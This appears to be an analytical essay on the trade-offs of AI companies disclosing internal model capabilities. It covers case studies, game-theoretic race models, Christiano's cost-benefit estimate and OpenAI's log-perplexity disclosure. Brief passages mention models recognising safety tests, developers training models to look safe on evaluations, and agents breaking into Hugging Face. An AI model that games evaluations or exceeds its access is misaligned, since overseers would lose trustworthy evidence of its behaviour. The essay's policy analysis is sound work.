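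DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's full method and code on 15 July 2021. By then David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built its own system, RoseTTAFold, and described it in a preprint in mid-June. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2 and beat the other methods from the 2020 contest.

Baker's group wrote that they had explored network designs using related ideas after DeepMind presented its results. This is unusually good evidence that the presentation helped them. However, DeepMind had disclosed more than its score. In November it described AlphaFold 2 as an attention-based network (one that learns which parts of its input bear on each other) trained end to end as a single system, and its researchers outlined the design at the contest's conference. Baker's group therefore knew that the problem was solvable and had a sketch of the solution. The case shows how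 far an expert group can get with a sketch, but not how far it would have got with the score alone.

Without the announcement, Baker's group would have kept working on the problem. It had come second in the same contest and already used neural networks to predict distances and angles within proteins. It might have reached RoseTTAFold's accuracy a few months later, or only by the next contest in 2022, and the dates are consistent with either. We can also learn little from this example about fundraising or commercial pressure, because the rival was a university laboratory that gave its system away.

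### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a demanding American school mathematics contest with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The full reasoning would have been excellent material for distillation.

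OpenAI withheld the training method but disclosed the general direction. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that performance kept improving with both more of this training and more time to think about each question. Competitors who read that knew where to spend their computing budgets. Even if OpenAI had published only the scores, anyone who used the model could have guessed part of this, because the model paused before replying and OpenAI charged for reasoning that customers couldn't see.

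DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after o1. The finished R1 followed on 20 January 2025, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the method. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, level with the full version of o1. DeepSeek's researchers credited o1 with introducing the idea of improving results through longer reasoning.

But DeepSeek had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, it had published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. DeepSeek would probably have built a reasoning model without o1, and o1 probably led it to put more computing power into the idea and let the chains of reasoning grow longer. If so, o1 did speed DeepSeek up, but perhaps only by months. Alibaba and Google also released reasoning models before the end of 2024.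 All three companies may have been following OpenAI, or approaching the same idea from the same published research.

Distillation may also explain how quickly R1 followed o1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it after R1 appeared, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers later wrote that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that some had got into their data from the web. If distillation helped, the four-month delay reflects access to OpenAI's models as well as the news about o1.

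The usual delay between American and Chinese models doesn't show how long Chinese companies would have taken without any announcements. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, and R1 arrived about three months sooner than that average would suggest. But American companies announced and sold the other models too, so the average already includes whatever acceleration their announcements caused.

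### Claude Mythos Preview

News of Anthropic's Mythos model came out by accident in late March 2026, when a misconfigured content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public. The Decoder reports that they included drafts of a blog post about a finished model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The drafts also described the model as larger than Anthropic's existing Opus models and very expensive to run. This gave competitors a clue about method as well as capability, because it suggested that making models larger still made them more capable.

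Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. The third was a set of weaknesses in Linux that the model had combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

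Anthropic withheld the model from general release, along with the details of unfixed flaws. For many of those flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the withheld details, so that people can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed its account. Anthropic said only one thing in the announcement about how it built the model, which was that the hacking ability came from general skill at coding and reasoning.

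Defenders acted quickly. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. By then Anthropic was also adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Partners were now finding flaws faster than they could verify and repair them.

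Most of this benefit came from using the model, which only the partners could do. A hospital outside the programme got the warning and, eventually, some repaired software. Giving partners access also had a competitive downside that the announcement alone did not, because one launch partner, Google, builds its own frontier models.

Governments used the April warning in several ways. Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and reported the results, and the National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI to find vulnerabilities. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export-control rules. The order covered different models, so it is weak evidence of what the warning achieved.

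AISI's tests also show how soon a competitor caught up. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

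Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so one model could be considerably better than the other. By May, AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulated attack that GPT-5.5 had not. OpenAI had caught up with the version Anthropic announced, but perhaps not with the newer one.

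The news probably did very little to help OpenAI get there. Days before the leak, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud" and expected to have it ready in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI was already closing its video app, Sora, to free computing power for Spud and other priorities. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5, which came out about a month after Altman's memo. The leak and the announcement came too late to affect pretraining. They could have affected the last stages of training or testing, but there is no sign that they changed the schedule.

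The wider trend also predates the news. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. Two companies made similar jumps within weeks of each other, which points more to a shared cause, such as better general training for coding, than to one company copying the other.

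Epoch AI reports that some sceptics think Anthropic may have exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But the matching scores make Anthropic's warning look more urgent, because defenders outside its programme had only 16 days before a comparable model went on sale.

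We cannot tell from GPT-5.5 how the news affected models that companies began to train after April. Some competitors may have put more effort into their models' hacking ability once they knew how far Anthropic had got, or used the news to raise money. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Even if they do, it will be hard to tell how much the announcement helped, because by then those companies will also have had better chips, more published research and, if Anthropic's figures are right, many millions of Claude's answers to learn from.

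## Weighing faster competition against public understanding

News of a capability can make AI more dangerous even if competitors learn nothing from it about how to build the capability. A company that finds out a rival is close behind may cut its safety tests short to stay ahead. But the same news may lead voters and officials to demand more safety tests. Researchers have studied the competitive effect with mathematical models of races, but most of these models leave out the public. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to weigh the benefits of better understanding against the harms of faster progress.

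### When rivals know each other's capabilities

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety effort s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

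A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, each team knows every team's capability.

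Suppose there are two teams, their capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ. The laggard's AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about that much to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard. The laggard will therefore stay behind as long as

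s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its safety to about 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would do better by overtaking. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to about 0.17, while with a gap of 0.6 or more it could be completely safe.

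Public knowledge of teams' capabilities is dangerous when the teams are close in capability and reassuring when they are far apart. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger arises if all of them are weak. The stronger a team is, the more care it takes, because it will probably win anyway. A weak team cuts its safety, but it wins only if all the others are weak too.

Which case is worse depends on how much skill varies between teams, compared with the most a team can gain by cutting safety (1 point). Solving the equations for two teams with an enmity of 0.6, and averaging over all the capabilities they might have, gives these risks of disaster:

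| What teams know | Capability between 0 and 1 | Capability between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 58% | 21% |
| Every team's capability | 48% | 27% |

Publicity makes the race safer when capability varies little and more dangerous when it varies a lot. As the range of capability grows, the two teams are less likely to be close, but the chance that both are weak falls even faster. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger rises the more teams know about each other, but the table shows an exception, which they acknowledge later in the paper.

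Ignorance is always safest, but no company can choose it, because every company knows a good deal about its own models. The choice is therefore between the last two rows, where the race model doesn't settle whether to disclose.

Close competition can sometimes be safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of rival states, a larger gap between bitter enemies raises the risk, since the laggard may deploy a risky technology before it has caught up.

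### How much luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' race the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the same set-up for two states, but let the weaker one win by luck. If a state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

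1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how reliably a higher score wins. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever it does. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and over 99% if m is 50.

Luck matters most to rivals who are level. Suppose two equally capable teams know that they are equal, and both choose safety s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the cut gains it mεse/4. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

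s = 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.6, both teams are completely safe if decisiveness (m) is below about 3.3. Their safety falls to 0.56 when m is 6 and 0.17 when m is 20. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, which amounts to an infinite m, the gap is zero and neither team takes any precautions.

This changes the comparison between private and public information. When decisiveness is very low, every race is completely safe. At moderate levels, private information is the most dangerous, because weak states still gamble, while states that know they are level have little to gain from gambling. Public information becomes the most dangerous only when decisiveness is high. In one example, with capability between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this happens at a decisiveness of 6. Even then, publicity may add little danger. If the higher score always wins, the risk in the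 same example is about 49.5% with either private or public information.

It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI companies is. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that leading labs regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety research, contrary to the predictions of Armstrong and colleagues' model. They took this as a sign that the path of development was at least moderately uncertain. However, they expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is a version of an existing one, and frontier models increasingly fit that description. Some luck remains, since companies can predict a new model's average error better than its abilities.

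Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their model to the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. They use the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, as an example of information intensifying competition instead. The Americans learned from it that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, revived a delayed programme, and launched their own satellite four months later.

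These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since the researchers chose them and nobody can measure how decisive a race was in the 1950s. The missile case does show that rivals may react more strongly to a boast they can't check than they would to the facts. That is an argument against vague hints about powerful unreleased AI models.

### What the race models leave out

Both models treat capability as fixed, so they leave out how news can speed up development by showing that something is possible or by helping rivals raise money. Both also assume a single race with one winner. Frontier companies compete over a long series of AI models, and a lead may last only weeks, as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking did. This gives a company less reason to risk a disaster to win one round. Emery-Xu and colleagues list further omissions, including that states can't choose what to reveal,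 stay out of the race or make agreements.

Agreements to slow down are now under public discussion. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman and other industry leaders voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop tools for a slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down on their own.

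In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a constant pace. Whenever AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, the leader prefers to pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels they may race or pause, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

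Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its model. The longer the delay, the harder it is to sustain a slowdown. For example, safety research might advance at half the speed at which firms could develop AI. A firm that secretly races for six months while its rival keeps to the safe pace would then gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before the rival can respond. Publicity about internal models therefore makes restraint easier. This effect could not appear in either of the older models of the race, because their teams choose only once. But the firms only need to see each other's progress, so an inspector they both trust would work as well as a public announcement. If the risk to their profits is low, they will race even with full information.

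The models also assume that everyone calculates correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people actually behave by pairing participants in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps and earned them more money. Unsafe moves increased a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

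The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People played unsafely about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe move were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically fragile.

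Players always saw each other's moves, so the experiment didn't test whether secrecy would have made them safer. The results suggest that companies respond to their rivals' carelessness as well as their rivals' progress, if executives behave like the participants. So news that a competitor has a powerful model may do less harm if the competitor also describes its precautions, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

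The most important omission for this debate from Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race is the public. The model has no voters, journalists or regulators, although a reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* suggested adding a government regulator. In the right-hand column of the table above, publicity raises the risk of disaster from 21% to 27%. If publicity also leads a government, with probability q, to force the winner to be completely safe, the risk becomes roughly 27% × (1 − q), which is less than 21% if q is more than about 0.2. No one knows the value of q, and a government can't easily bind foreign companies, but assuming that q is zero biases the comparison towards secrecy.

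Emery-Xu and colleagues' treatment of South Africa's nuclear programme has the same omission. They classify the programme as low-risk because South Africa built six bombs in secret by 1990 without setting off a race. They also say secrecy kept the international response moderate, because other countries didn't realise how far the programme had got. Anyone who thinks outsiders should have been able to respond would count that as a drawback. AI companies may also become more secretive as they race harder, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this would make public debate about the risks more difficult.

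### Christiano's estimate

When he made his argument in 2023, Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team was testing whether language models could act as agents, and he wanted it to publish more of its test results, tasks and descriptions of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He was also willing to share small improvements in how to build agents if they were hard to separate from the results, which goes beyond disclosing capabilities.

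Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A developer may protect a model's weights poorly because it doesn't realise how much harm a thief could do with them. Another may rely on a safety test without knowing that its model can recognise tests. Governments also respond largely to what AI can do, and clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

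He accepted that the same information could attract investment and help researchers, but thought the effect was small. The people pushing hardest to advance AI already understood the models, so the information would mostly be new to outsiders. Those developers were also already short of chips and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would add little.

He also argued that some of the lost time comes back. If a company makes an easy improvement this year, nobody can make the same improvement in three years' time, so later progress is slower. He guessed that a day of acceleration through better agents would return about half a day later, and regarded anything from 0 to 0.9 days as reasonable. A later day would be worth about two present ones, he thought, because researchers would be able to study dangerous systems directly. If r is the fraction of a day returned and v is the value of a later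 day, the net effect of losing one day now is

r × v − 1.

| Days returned | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Under Christiano's central guesses, the benefits and harms of acceleration cancel out. He thought later days might be worth much more than twice as much as earlier ones, which would make acceleration beneficial overall. But if only a quarter of a day is regained later for each day lost now, later days must be worth four times as much for acceleration to break even.

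His overall estimate, which he called a wild guess, was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harms of acceleration. If the benefits are half as large as he thought and the harms are twice as large, the benefits are still 1.25 to 2.5 times the harms.

The ratio is more sensitive to the returned time. Suppose 0.4 of a day is returned and later days are worth twice as much. A day of acceleration then has a net cost of 0.2 days. If no time is returned, the cost is a whole day, five times as much, and a ratio between 5 and 10 falls to between 1 and 2. A modest overestimate of the benefits would then be enough to reverse the conclusion.

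### The Open Philanthropy survey

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, faced a similar decision in 2023. Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer there, wanted to pay researchers to measure what language models could do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, so she sent a survey to 47 people to find out whether they thought it was still worth doing. All were relatively senior and had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

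Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned positive overall, 4 had no idea and 1 leaned negative. Many found the question hard. Only 16 reported a positive first instinct, and 11 felt torn. Kokotajlo answered "positive".

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. The choice of people is a bigger problem than the missing replies. Cotra picked them herself and told them she wanted to launch the project and thought the benefits outweighed the harm. The survey wasn't anonymous, and a commenter objected that someone with so much influence over funding in the field should have had an independent party run it. She was also married to Christiano, although his organisation wasn't eligible for the money.

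The survey also covered a narrower question than whether companies should disclose what their internal models can do. Respondents judged a programme of research grants, not a company announcement that competitors would read the same day. Their answers show that, in 2023, many people who were worried about AI didn't regard measuring its capabilities as too dangerous. The answers are much weaker evidence about unreleased models in 2026.

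### Which premises still hold in 2026

The returned time now looks like the weakest part of Christiano's argument. His estimate assumed that companies were spending billions on larger models and very little on agents, which left easy improvements for anyone who tried. Companies now invest heavily in agents, which by his own reasoning should reduce the returned time. The average across all kinds of AI progress has to be zero, because if everything happens a day sooner, powerful AI arrives a day sooner. Heavily funded areas should fall below that average.

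METR has also found that AI is speeding up AI research, so an advance today may make later progress faster. Christiano expected AI to eventually do much of the research. He argued that this would make later time harder to get back but also more valuable, and that the two effects would cancel out. They may cancel out, but only if outsiders have some way to use that time.

Christiano was probably right that time would become more valuable. Safety researchers can now study far more capable systems, and politicians pay much more attention to AI. But this means some of the more valuable days have already arrived. An announcement that speeds up AI in 2026 uses up time that Christiano, writing in 2023, wanted to save. The trade is still good if days in 2028 will be worth twice as much as days now, but poor if the critical period has already begun.

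Christiano also thought that agents were an unusually safe kind of AI, because they worked through steps that people could read and understand. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that developers would get better agents by training them directly on complicated tasks, which would make the agents harder to check. Developers have since done much more of this training, using reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Another commenter pointed out, and Christiano agreed, that the case for sharing information doesn't depend on agents being safe. But if agents aren't unusually safe, there is less reason to be relaxed about speeding up their development.

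His claim that leading companies were already moving about as fast as they could has held up better, as the timing of GPT-5.5 suggests. The claim that outsiders gain the most from disclosure is also stronger now in one respect, because the public could try GPT-4 in 2023 but can't try today's internal models. Competitors can't try them either, so they also learn more from an announcement than they did in 2023.

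The benefits still depend on somebody acting on the information. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and answered "no idea" in Cotra's survey, doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do once they learned a dangerous capability had arrived. He also worried that tests would create a false sense of security, or that developers would train their models to look safe on them. The response to Mythos Preview is partial evidence against his doubt about plans, since people knew what to do with a warning about software flaws. But nobody has a comparable plan for what to do if a company announces that its AI can do most of the company's research. In that case, the value of disclosure depends on whether governments and companies can agree to slow down.

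## How much a capability figure reveals about training

Companies that agree to slow down need a way to compare their progress. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they use log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token. The post also included OpenAI's own figures for models from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased internal model. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

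Developers measure log-perplexity after pretraining and before any later training, so anyone who reads the figure learns how well pretraining worked.

### Calculating log-perplexity

A developer takes a text the model has never seen and looks up, for each token, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text has N tokens and these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

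log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 100% and score 0. A model that gives one correct token 90% and the next 10% scores 1.2, as does a model that gives both 30%. The formula e^(−score) converts a score back into an average probability. This average is a geometric mean, which penalises confident mistakes more than an ordinary average does.

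| | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The percentages assume natural logarithms, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) also uses to explain OpenAI's chart. With base-2 logarithms, GPT-3.5's figure would be about 50%.

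A rise from 37% to 47% per token compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the exact right passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does (e^(0.23 × 100)). Much of any computer program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, is easy to predict, so further gains have to come mostly from the harder tokens.

OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on results from this sample to judge its progress in pretraining.

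### What a rival learns

The chart shows competitors where OpenAI stands and how fast it is moving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a 2026 paper for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would take five or six months to get from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. At the older rate, it would take around three years. The newer line covers less than a year of releases, so a rival would be unwise to base long-term plans on it.

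The slow average before 2026 also hides a long stall in log-perplexity, which fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly moved. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining, including the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

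OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. The model's log-perplexity was about the same as GPT-4o's, so OpenAI had made it much better at reasoning without a better underlying text predictor. This would have been valuable news at the time. A rival that knew it could have concluded that its existing models were good enough to start from. By November 2026 all the large developers had reasoning models, and the old figures revealed little. The recent figures are more sensitive because they show that OpenAI is again improving its models through pretraining.

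Outsiders can learn more from the curve by combining it with other facts. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the anonymous commentator gw started from Greg Brockman's description of Spud, the model released as GPT-5.5, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Industry observers also widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after Spud, which was enough time for one of the largest training runs, usually estimated by outsiders at three or four months. From this, gw inferred that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then used its spare computing power for a series of larger models.

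gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but regards it as the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. A footnote in Pachocki's post largely agrees. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the latest models. Google had warned the researchers behind the transparency index that rivals could combine individually harmless facts in this way. Yet gw ended up with a history of OpenAI's pretraining and no recipe. A competitor who reads it knows that OpenAI fixed something, but not what was wrong or how to fix it.

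### What stays hidden

The chart plots log-perplexity against dates and gives no compute figures, so a rival can't tell whether OpenAI found a better way to train or simply used more compute. Raschka would love to see the same chart with training compute in place of the dates.

A rival that knew how much compute OpenAI had used to train a model could use the formula in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, L = aC^b + c, to estimate how much more efficient OpenAI's training had become. In this formula, more compute (C) lowers the log-perplexity (L) only towards a floor, c. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 0.5 and b is −0.1. GPT-4, at 0.91, is then 0.41 above the floor, and the model at 0.76 is 0.26 above it. With GPT-4's training method, OpenAI would have needed (0.41/0.26)^10, or about 95 times as much compute, to reach 0.76. If a rival found out that OpenAI had used only 10 times as much, it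 would conclude that OpenAI's training had become about 9.5 times as efficient.

The answer depends heavily on the floor:

| Assumed floor | Compute needed with GPT-4's method | Efficiency gain if compute rose tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 times as much | 1.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 95 times as much | 9.5-fold |
| 0.6 | about 750 times as much | about 75-fold |

Pachocki writes that even OpenAI doesn't know the floor. A rival could try to estimate it by training a series of small models and testing them all on the same text, but it would need OpenAI's private code. So even if the compute figures leaked, most competitors would still have a very wide range of possible answers.

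Even an exact efficiency figure would not show what caused the gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the possible causes by training small models on different combinations of published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient. A rival who knew only the combined figure might spend years improving its architecture when cleaning its data would have helped more. Patel and Han's largest models used only 10^19 operations, far fewer than frontier models use, so the split may be different at the frontier. If data matters as much there, though, a log-perplexity figure reveals very little about the most valuable part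 of the method.

### Why OpenAI published anyway

Pachocki acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but wrote that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. According to PYMNTS, he did not propose a first limit or a date. It would have been hard to propose a limit in units that OpenAI refused to report for its own models.

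OpenAI soon learned something about its rivals in return, which partly made up for what it had revealed. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft had used OpenAI's test set, with permission, and the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so the two companies' numbers are directly comparable. MAI-2 Base is 0.059 short of the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems, a gap that OpenAI would close in about four and a half months at its recent rate.

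Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case. With that access, Microsoft can estimate the floor better than other rivals can, and it could use that estimate to work out how efficiently OpenAI trains if it learns how much compute OpenAI used, so the most useful version of the disclosure went privately to one competitor.

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and the other leading developers to follow OpenAI's example. He didn't mind if their figures were not comparable at first, because changes between one company's models are informative on their own. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, suspected that Anthropic had already given METR equivalent figures for its confidential review. He argued that the figures couldn't be very sensitive commercially if OpenAI was willing to publish them. But OpenAI had said that they were sensitive and that it had decided to publish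 them anyway. Another company might lose more by publishing, for example if its figures revealed a breakthrough that rivals didn't suspect.

Anthropic answered on 4 December, though Mowshowitz had thought securities law might keep it silent until mid-December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's own curve and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution. He considers log-perplexity an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

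IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. OpenAI had published nothing comparable about its compute. From Anthropic's curve and the compute ceiling, rivals can estimate what results a developer can get within that limit, and a company that has used more compute for worse results now knows that its training is inefficient. However, the ceiling covers many models at once, and rivals can't place their own models on Anthropic's curve unless they run the same test.

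### Doubts about the measure

The most serious limitation is that log-perplexity leaves out everything a model gains from later training. Pachocki says so himself: reasoning at length makes a model far more capable without reducing its log-perplexity. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

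| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same log-perplexity, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. More recently, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, yet its log-perplexity was similar to that of GPT-4.5, released more than a year earlier.

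Publishing a model's log-perplexity is a poor substitute for telling the public what the model can do. If the developer also publishes test results, competitors can work out which stage of training produced an improvement, which they couldn't do from either figure alone. When log-perplexity stays level and test scores jump, the gain must have come from later training or from letting the model use more computation when answering.

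A model's log-perplexity also depends on its tokenizer. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, but one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250. If the first model has a log-perplexity of 0.80, the second has 0.64, because it spreads the same total error over more tokens. Suleyman suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte instead, which divides the total error by the file's size and so doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

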